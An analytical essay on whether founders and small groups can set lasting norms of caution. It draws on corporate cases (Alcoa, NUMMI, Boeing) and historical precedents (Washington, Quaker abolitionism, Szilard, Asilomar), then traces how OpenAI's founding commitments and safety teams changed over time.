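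These studies cover hired managers, but no board chose the founders of Anthropic or Meta for their style. A company whose founder has unusual views about risk gets those views from the founder. Founders might therefore have more personal influence than these studies suggest, but the studies can't confirm it.

### Worker safety at Alcoa

Averages can hide a few leaders who made a large difference. The usual example is Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), Charles Duhigg writes that O'Neill told investors at his first meeting with them that his priority was worker safety, and that one investor rushed out to tell clients to sell their shares.

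O'Neill then required the head of each business unit to report any injury there to him within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent it from happening again. To meet the deadline, managers built faster ways to hear from the factory floor. Promotion depended on complying. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive because fumes at a Mexican plant had made workers ill and headquarters had not heard about it.

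When Paul O'Neill arrived at Alcoa, the company had about 1.9 injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work per 100 workers each year. By the time he left, it had around 0.2. The rate stayed low afterwards, which suggests that the safety norm no longer depended on him.

Some of the fall in Alcoa's injury figures may have had other causes. American workplaces became safer in the 1990s. Managers whose promotion depends on low injury figures also have a reason to hide injuries, or to bring a hurt worker back the next day to sit at a desk, although O'Neill punished concealment much more visibly than accidents. Still, neither explanation easily accounts for a fall of about 90%. Alcoa's profits also rose steeply, but the price of aluminium had a lot to do with that, so the rise proves little about safety.

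O'Neill also had some advantages. Alcoa was already safer than most American manufacturers when he took over, so he strengthened a norm instead of reversing one. Workers and their unions also wanted safer plants. Minor injuries are frequent, so managers could see within months whether a change had worked. An AI company trying to prevent a rare disaster gets much less feedback.

### Toyota's methods at General Motors

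General Motors closed its car factory in Fremont, California, in 1982. It was one of the company's worst, with frequent wildcat strikes and about a fifth of the workforce absent on a typical day. Two years later the factory reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota ran the plant. Around 85% of the first workers came from the old factory, and they kept the same union.

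Toyota sent several hundred of the Fremont workers to Japan to work alongside people who already used its methods. Back in Fremont, they worked in small teams, and anyone who saw a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. At the old factory, stopping the line was one of the worst things a worker could do. Toyota also promised to avoid layoffs except as a last resort. When sales fell in 1988, it kept the promise and used the spare time for training.

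Absences at NUMMI fell to a few per cent. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with a conventional General Motors plant and a Toyota plant in Japan.

| Plant | Assembly hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |

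This is some of the best evidence that a workforce can change its norms within a couple of years without changing most of its members. A worker who pulls the cord needs to believe that the team leader will come and help and that nobody will mind. At NUMMI, workers saw that happen every day. But they had also lost their jobs and knew the factory could close again. The plant was legally a new company with new managers, which fits Wentworth's view that improvement usually comes when a new institution replaces an old one.

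General Motors could study NUMMI whenever it liked but still struggled to copy it. Its managers spent time there and then moved to different parts of the company, where they were usually the only ones who had seen the system work. According to *NUMMI*, a 2010 This American Life radio documentary, one manager gave orders to photograph every inch of the plant and make another factory look the same. At the company's factory in Van Nuys, California, many workers and supervisors resisted. Supervisors saw the new system as a threat to their authority, and workers suspected it was a way to cut jobs. General Motors closed that factory in 1992.

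A cord is cheap to install, but it achieves nothing if workers expect trouble for pulling it. Workers at Van Nuys also had not yet been through the job losses that made people at Fremont willing to try something new. Suppliers and car designs that made good work harder may have mattered too. It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to norms, but General Motors clearly needed more than a description of what Toyota did.

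### Boeing after the merger

Leaders can also weaken a norm, and many people believe this happened at Boeing. The company bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's second-in-command and later its chief executive. He said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would operate like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

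Boeing's leaders moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, about 2,000 miles from the engineers who designed its airliners. They also set tougher financial targets and left suppliers to design and build much of the 787, which entered service more than three years late. Engineers and technical staff had gone on strike for 40 days in 2000, partly because they felt that the company no longer respected them.

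Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives describes a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who checked the safety of its designs on the regulator's behalf. About 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These answers measure the norm on speaking up fairly directly.

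The story that the merger ruined Boeing has some weak points. No comparable survey exists from before 1997, so nobody knows how many employees would have said the same then. Phil Condit, the chief executive who agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters, was an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing. Competition from Airbus grew much stronger in the same period, and the threat of losing a large order to Airbus in 2011 pushed Boeing into updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The regulator had also handed more of its work to Boeing's own staff. Either change could have put pressure on engineers under different leaders.

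If the merger did contribute to the MAX crashes, the delay is worrying, because the first crash came more than 20 years later. O'Neill could track Alcoa's safety over time by its injuries, but a company that slowly becomes less careful about rare accidents may see only good results for years.

All three companies are famous because so much happened at them, and few people write books about chief executives whose safety campaigns failed to lower the injury rate. The cases therefore help show how leaders changed a norm, but they provide almost no evidence of how often such attempts work.

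### Start-ups then and AI companies now

Leading AI researchers today can easily leave a company they dislike and find another job, as engineers at the Stanford firms could in Silicon Valley in the late 1990s. An AI company that breaks an understanding with its early employees should probably expect many of them to leave, as long-serving employees did in Baron and colleagues' study.

Stock-market listings are another likely parallel for Anthropic, although its employees have far more money at stake. One founder told the Stanford researchers that the company had worried a lot about whether employees would stay motivated once they could sell their shares, because everyone had spent six years working towards the listing. Employee turnover tended to rise in the year after a firm went public and then fall, but changes in workforce size explained much of that.

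In other ways the comparison is weak. Anthropic had more than twice as many employees in September 2026 as the largest Stanford firm had in 1996, and about 60 times as many as the median one. The Stanford firms could fail within months if they lost a few key people. A frontier company with tens of billions of dollars would be more likely to survive a bad change of blueprint, so the threat of failure would deter its leaders less, and they might change blueprints more easily than the Stanford founders could.

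The project also measured how companies hired, kept and supervised people, but not what those people believed about risk. If a company kept hiring people who fit in and trusting colleagues to keep one another in line, its blueprint would stay the same under the Stanford scheme, even if fitting in had come to mean shipping quickly instead of being careful.

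## Historical precedents of small groups setting norms

The Alcoa and Stanford start-up examples cover what happened inside single companies, mostly over a few years, but a norm of pacing would have to hold between rivals, possibly for decades. Some historical cases are on that scale, and people who write about AI have drawn on them for years.

### The precedents on offer

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill takes British abolitionism as a model for longtermism, a movement concerned with people in the distant future. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) examines that choice. Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade assumed it could not be changed. When a few activists in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. MacAskill also describes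 the Quaker Benjamin Lay, a lonelier figure who harangued slaveholders in Philadelphia for 27 years. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, presents him as an example to follow.

George Washington gave up direct power in exchange for a system that could defend his principles for longer, according to *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, an essay by one of the people who built LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The essay warns that people who gather power for a good cause often lose control of what they have built.

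Dario Amodei has compared himself with the atomic scientists, and so has William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years. Saunders used to imagine himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He draws a grim lesson from that history. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, but had no say in its use six years later. A petition that Szilard organised in 1945 never reached President Truman.

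The most commonly cited precedent is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, and Quartz both offer it as a lesson for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held its own invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017, which produced a list of AI principles.

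The stories of Washington, the Quakers, Szilard and Asilomar are documented well enough to test. In each case, it matters how many people acted, what power they had, whether anyone could gain by ignoring the norm, how long the norm lasted, and whether laws had to replace it.

### Washington and the third term

Washington announced in September 1796 that he would not stand for a third term as president, and he left office the following March. Scheinman recounts in *The First President Gives Notice* that John Quincy Adams, then a diplomat in Europe, hoped the retirement would become a foundation for the country's whole future policy. No president won a third term until Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940.

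Peabody (2001), in *George Washington, Presidential Term Limits, and the Problem of Reluctant Political Leadership*, argues that people misread both Washington's views and the history of the custom when they say he meant to set a term limit. The Heritage Foundation's *Presidential Term Limit* likewise notes that Washington did not believe in limiting terms on principle. In 1788 he told the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no sense in denying the country the services of whoever seemed most capable in an emergency. His farewell address gave more personal reasons for leaving office, including "the increasing weight of years".

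Washington had another chance to state a principle in 1799, when Connecticut's governor, Jonathan Trumbull, wrote that the country needed him back (Mount Vernon, *The Secret Plot to Push Washington Into a Third Term*). He refused, but mainly because he thought voters now cared only about party, so he would win no more votes than any other Federalist.

Thomas Jefferson turned George Washington's retirement into a rule. In 1807 he told the Vermont legislature that unless the constitution or custom limited a president's service, the office would in practice be held for life. He did not want to be the first to go beyond the example of his "illustrious predecessor". Like Washington, an AI company's founder could start a norm without meaning to, but would have little control over how successors interpreted it.

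The two-term norm lasted 143 years, but few presidents had the chance to break it. Between Washington and Franklin Roosevelt, only six completed two consecutive terms: Jefferson, Madison, Monroe, Jackson, Grant and Wilson. Grant sought a third term in 1880, three years after leaving office, and lost his party's nomination. Wilson hoped for the nomination in 1920 even though a stroke had disabled him. Theodore Roosevelt, who had served most of another president's term as well as one of his own, ran again in 1912 and lost. These men were willing to break the custom, but other people stopped them. In 1875, when Grant's supporters were talking about a third term, the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly that it would be unwise and unpatriotic.

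In 1940 that resistance was too weak. Germany had overrun France, and Roosevelt said he was running to keep America out of the war. Some important supporters left his campaign, according to the National Constitution Center, but he won easily, and won again in 1944. The norm had given way in the kind of emergency for which Washington had wanted an exception. According to Annenberg Classroom, the Republicans who took control of Congress in the 1946 elections made a constitutional term limit one of their main aims. Congress passed the amendment in 1947, and the states ratified it in 1951.

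The two-term norm was also easy to keep. The limit was clear, the whole country could see a breach, and a president could comply without anyone else's help. A founder who promised to hand over a company on a fixed date would be in much the same position, but slowing the company down would be different because the benefit would depend on what rivals did next.

### The Quakers and slaveholding

The Quaker campaign is closer to what advocates of persuasion have in mind, because its leaders belonged to the organisation they wanted to change. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting governed the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, with quarterly and monthly meetings under it. A clerk recorded the sense of the meeting, without a vote, once members had nearly agreed, so a determined minority could block a decision for years.

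Many early Quakers owned slaves, including many of the leaders. Four men from Germantown sent a protest to the monthly meeting in 1688. The monthly meeting passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to act. From 1718 a committee called the Overseers of the Press checked members' manuscripts for anything likely to cause contention. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026) argues that this committee, and not just moral blindness, explains why slaveholding lasted so long after Quakers had worked out the biblical case against it. Benjamin Lay published his attack on slaveholders in 1737 without the committee's approval. At the yearly meeting the next year, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people nearby, and the Quakers disowned him.

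John Woolman, a tailor and shopkeeper from New Jersey, was gentler. He drafted an essay against slaveholding in 1746, aged 26, but didn't submit it to the overseers until 1754. By then they included Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher who also opposed slavery, and they approved it. According to Kaharas's *1754*, the essay reached more readers than any earlier antislavery work by a Quaker. Also in 1754, the yearly meeting sent out its own letter condemning slavery.

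In 1758 the meeting considered what to do about members who bought slaves. Philadelphia Reflections' *John Woolman Reports on Yearly Meeting, 1758* reproduces Woolman's account. He wrote that nobody openly defended slavery in general, but some members worried about upsetting their brethren and wanted to wait for God to open a way. Woolman replied that delay was unjust to the people in bondage. The meeting decided to bar anyone who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and appointed Woolman and four others to visit slaveholders at home and urge them to free the people they held.

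If Woolman's account is right, the members no longer believed in slavery by then but still felt a duty to keep the peace about it. His speech may have mattered less for its arguments than for showing how little opposition there was. Visits also made the subject harder to avoid, since a slaveholder who might have ignored an essay had to answer someone sitting in the parlour.

Progress was still slow. In 1774 the meeting banned the buying and selling of slaves and told owners to free the people they held as soon as they could. American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* prints extracts from the minutes of September 1776, four years after Woolman's death. They record that many members had recently signed papers freeing their slaves and, with sorrow, that many others had not, despite years of visits. The meeting asked local meetings to try once more. If an owner still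 refused, they were to "testify their disunion", which meant expulsion. Persuasion had converted many slaveholders in 18 years, but the Quakers needed a threat to get the rest to free their slaves.

Later generations gave Woolman more of the credit than the documents support. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, written for the bicentenary, says not one slaveholder remained in the yearly meeting after 20 years. But Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* describes papers freeing 339 people between 1765 and 1790, which suggests the process took longer. Kaharas notes that a modern editor of Woolman's journal names him as the author of the 1754 letter, but the minutes don't list him on the committee that wrote it or among those who signed it. Woolman and Benezet did write to the Quakers of Virginia that year, but that letter makes no obvious mention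 of slavery.

Annapolis Friends (2023) list several other causes. A movement against moral decline had begun among Quakers in Ireland, England and America in the mid-1750s. The Seven Years' War brought persecution of those who refused to fight, and interrupted Atlantic trade. Slaveholding had also become less common among the leaders. *Quakers and Slavery* (Soderlund, 1985) estimates that the share of the yearly meeting's leaders who owned slaves fell from well over half around 1700 to about a tenth by the mid-1750s. Most of the people Woolman had to convince in 1758 therefore had no slaves to give up. Founders of AI companies have much more at stake financially, because their wealth is largely in their companies' shares.

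Competition was also a smaller obstacle for the Quakers than it is for AI companies. A Quaker farmer who freed his enslaved workers had to pay wages that a neighbour of another faith did not, and could lose business as a result. But freeing them still did good, whatever the neighbour chose. If one AI company slows down while another races to build the same dangerous system, the first company's restraint may achieve very little.

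Quakers kept their ban on owning slaves until American law also prohibited it. Pennsylvania passed an act for gradual abolition in 1780, and slavery ended nationally in 1865. Agreement on anything beyond the ban was more fragile. *Why Quakers and Slavery?* finds that Quakers reached some kind of consensus on the issue only between 1758 and 1827, and attributes this to changes in Quaker belief and practice. The norm against owning slaves was clear and the meetings could enforce it, but members continued to disagree about whether to shelter fugitives or join campaigns with outsiders.

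### Szilard and the fission papers

Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret is the best historical match for an agreement among rival laboratories. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* tells the story using the participants' letters, cables and later interviews. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how to produce one, and soon proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his idea unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents. Szilard predicted that people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

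News of uranium fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and laboratories in New York and Paris were trying to find out whether it did. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that he might cable later with a proposal. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning his fission research but saying nothing about secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French published their first result.

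By the end of March Szilard had gained wide support for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority of his colleagues. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the main American journal joined in.

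Joliot refused within a week. He believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also strongly doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news release that wrongly said an American group had already announced their result. Szilard had persuaded some influential physicists but had not got them to write the letter. Weart adds that the French knew of only two people behind the proposal, both refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics community, and might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

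The French paper of 22 April 1939 estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both began official research, so one laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a study that MIRI commissioned from the researcher Katja Grace on whether Szilard was a good precedent for AI. It also concludes that Joliot's publication started several countries' weapons programmes.

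Szilard did better the following year. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. Fermi had just found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. In May 1940 Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb.

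Two physicists at Berkeley then published a closely related discovery without noticing its connection with bombs. Protests over the paper helped another physicist, Gregory Breit, set up a more formal system. Breit used his seat on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His committee decided which papers to hold back and promised the scientists that they would eventually get credit with the original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject. The government took no part, and an admiral had told Szilard that spring that the scientists were free to censor themselves.

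Fear changed more minds than argument did. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but German troops were now pursuing the remains of the French army. Breit had also removed two of Joliot's objections, because editors who agreed to delay a paper would delay competitors' papers too, and nobody would lose credit. AI companies could copy that part of the design for safety research. It would be less useful for capabilities research, because a company can profit from selling a better model whether or not anyone knows how it works.

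It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved. German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But a German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials seem to have decided that pure graphite would cost too much. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

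The voluntary system was needed only briefly. The Manhattan Project brought the research under military control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy about nuclear weapons a legal duty.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off an experiment of this kind. In July 1974, he and ten other prominent researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to pause two types of experiment until an international meeting could assess the danger. The first type would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second used DNA from animal viruses.

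About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) is by one of the four non-scientists at the meeting. Their job was to make the scientists understand how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Many biologists had arrived wanting to get back to work, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed any rules. After the lawyers' session on liability, opinion moved towards restrictions. On the last morning, nearly everyone accepted a plan that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and postponed the most dangerous ones.

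The moratorium lasted seven months. Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, wrote in 1995 that researchers everywhere had observed it. Such compliance is remarkable for a request with no legal force, and people who hope for a voluntary pause in AI development often cite the moratorium.

The biologists had several advantages, though. Their field was small, so most of the leading researchers knew one another. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and ended on a known date. A biologist who broke it in secret would also have gained little, because the reward for an experiment came from publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company, by contrast, can train a more capable model and use it to write code or do research without telling anyone.

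The government soon took over enforcement. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued guidelines that were based on the Asilomar plan but stricter in some respects. They banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others. Any laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. Private companies were free to ignore them, though most said they would comply.

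Competition began to strain the rules almost at once. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH greatly relaxed its guidelines from 1979. It could do so safely because years of experiments had shown the risk to be smaller than expected. Frontier AI companies also learn from experience, but each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

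Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference object mostly to who attended and what they discussed. Blue and Hogan (2024) describe it as an expert-driven model of regulation. They argue that the Future of Life Institute copied its faults when it invited a select group to write principles for AI and then called for a pause so that experts could draw up rules. The Asilomar organisers chose to leave out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. That made agreement easier, but it narrowed the debate from what biologists should do to how they could do it safely. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it.

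The participants also had interests to protect. They hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from doing it, and after 1976 many of them lobbied successfully against legislation. Some stood to make money. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on the technique in 1974. Both had signed the letter that year. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the patents eventually earned their two universities about $255 million.

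The moratorium required real restraint despite the researchers' self-interest. It delayed their work in a competitive field, and the rules they accepted turned out to be stricter than necessary. But self-interest probably helps explain why they agreed on containment in four days and left the harder questions alone. If AI company leaders met, they might find it similarly easy to agree on testing standards, and might never discuss whether to build the most dangerous systems at all.

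### How the four compare

| Precedent | Who acted | Their power | Could others gain by defecting? | How long the norm lasted | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two presidential terms | Washington, then Jefferson | Full control of their own candidacy | Yes, but only with the support of party and voters | 143 years | Constitutional amendment in 1951, after a breach |
| No slaveholding among Quakers | A few campaigners, then the yearly meeting | Moral standing, later the threat of expulsion | Yes, but without undoing what others had achieved | From 1776 until slavery ended | Gradual abolition in Pennsylvania from 1780 |
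| Unpublished fission research, 1939 | Szilard and a few friends | Almost none | Yes, and one refusal was enough | It never took hold | None |
| Unpublished fission research, 1940 | Szilard, Breit and journal editors | Control of what American journals printed | Not easily in America | Until military control replaced it | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | Eleven signatories, then about 150 participants | High standing in a small field | Little, since they would have had to publish | Seven months, then formal rules | Conditions on government funding from 1976 |

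Small groups started norms in four of the five rows. Szilard failed in 1939, and only his plan needed rival institutions in different countries to give up an advantage when any one of them could ruin it. His position most resembles that of a leader who wants every frontier company to pace. The successful groups either faced weaker competition or controlled something everybody needed, such as a journal, a place in a religious community or, in the NIH's case, money.

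Law or government eventually took over every norm that took hold, but the voluntary stage was still useful. Asilomar gave the NIH a plan to work from, and Breit's committee kept important results out of print well before the United States entered the war. But only the Quakers and the presidents kept a norm going for more than a few years without the state's help, and the Quakers did it by expelling people.

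### The attempts nobody remembers

Even where a norm took hold, the small group may not have been the cause. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people worried about AI and other global problems, the historian Christopher Brown discusses how anyone could know whether abolition was likely or could easily have failed. Nobody can test what would have happened in the 1750s without Woolman. If slaveholding was already dying out among Quaker leaders, he may have brought the ban forward by only a few years, though that would still have mattered enormously to the people his neighbours enslaved.

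The greater problem is that people choose precedents for their success. The Germantown protest of 1688 now appears in most histories of American abolition, but Quakers had lost track of it until its rediscovery in 1844. If the Quakers had kept their slaves, it might still be forgotten. Szilard's failure in 1939 is famous largely because of the bomb that followed.

A fairer test would compare the Quakers with other groups that tried the same thing. American Methodists, for example, resolved in December 1784 that members must free their slaves or leave. Their founder, John Wesley, detested slavery, and their leaders had more formal authority than Woolman had. But they were winning converts quickly in the South, where members objected strongly, and they suspended the rule within six months. Membership almost quadrupled between 1784 and 1790. This is roughly what the growth model predicts for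 an organisation that recruits mostly people who don't share its norm. A frontier company that multiplies its staff every two years has more in common with the Methodists than with the Quakers.

Asilomar also inspired a less successful effort. In December 2015, an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create genetically edited babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later, He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced that he had done it. Most scientists had followed the norm, and they condemned him. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born.

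Nobody has a complete list of the small groups that have tried to restrain a profession or an industry, so we can't calculate how often they succeed. Many attempts must have ended with an unanswered letter. The appeal to Joliot is documented because he replied and physicists kept the cables.

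## How founding norms fared inside the AI companies

The founders of the AI companies put many of their intentions in writing, and most of the documents are still online. Their dates help show when a company's leaders changed course and how large the company was at the time. The documents aren't proof of norms, because staff may never have expected one another to act on those intentions.

### OpenAI's early promises

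OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They hoped to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), but the copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible".

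By 2018 the founders were already qualifying their openness. In that year's charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also made an unusual promise, the closest of the early ones to a commitment on pacing. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

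In 2019 OpenAI gave up its founding norm of independence from financial return by setting up a "capped-profit" business that could pay investors and employees up to a limit. It explained that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and wanted to attract staff with start-up-style equity. It had only about 100 employees then, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all still there. The founders dropped the norm themselves, long before newcomers could have diluted it, because they thought the company couldn't afford to keep it.

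The promise to help a rival stayed in OpenAI's published documents for longer. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it, along with the cap on profits, as a protection against racing. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles* and wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The new version doesn't specify what would trigger this collaboration or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival, although the charter was still on the company's website in June.

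Altman also looked back at GPT-2, the 2019 language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. He called that worry "misplaced" but credited it with teaching the company to release models step by step. He drew a lesson about releasing models from this early caution, which is roughly the reverse of what Jefferson did when he turned Washington's retirement into a rule that Washington had never intended.

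### The quarrels behind Anthropic

The *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by To Vima traces the split to several years of disputes. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders.

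The next fight was about the research that led to ChatGPT. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's language models, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Radford, offered to step down rather than let him in. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei gave several reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified. Altman later promoted Dario Amodei and told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

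A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing two kinds of AI company. Market companies try to improve the world by selling useful products, while public-good companies do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo may be partly an after-the-fact justification, since he had already decided to leave. But nearly a dozen people left with him, and they probably did not all have a personal grievance against Brockman.

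Part of the explanation is also that investors were willing to fund people who left leading AI laboratories. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, have since left to start their own companies. With so much funding available, somebody would probably have left to start a rival even without the quarrels. The quarrels better explain why this group left, and why so many people who worried about safety left OpenAI at once.

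### Formal power against loyalty

OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure, and it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the same court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

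Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. The evidence against Altman included old quarrels involving Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left almost three years earlier.

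Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her position had some support in the charter, where OpenAI had written that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI.

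That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more supportive. The talks were extremely brief and ended, as Sutskever remembered it, over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Within days he signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and he later testified that he wanted to save the company.

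The letter is a poor measure of how many people were loyal to Altman. Employees had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so signing carried little risk. Once several hundred people had signed, anyone who hadn't was conspicuous. In Granovetter's terms, Microsoft's offer lowered everybody's threshold for signing, and each signature led more people to sign. Sutskever's signature shows that someone could sign while still believing much of the case against Altman.

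Staff had shares to lose only because OpenAI decided in 2019 to offer them equity. The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make 770 people work for a different one. By giving up one founding norm, OpenAI had therefore weakened the board that was meant to protect the others. Sutskever testified that he wasn't concerned about his own equity at the time, though Republic World reports that his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

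### Safety teams and the people who left them

After Altman's return, OpenAI broke up several teams that had carried its early concern with safety.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, as its leaders Sutskever and Leike left |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Absorbed into other teams in October 2024 |
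| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Seven staff moved to other teams in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Work divided among other teams in July 2026 |

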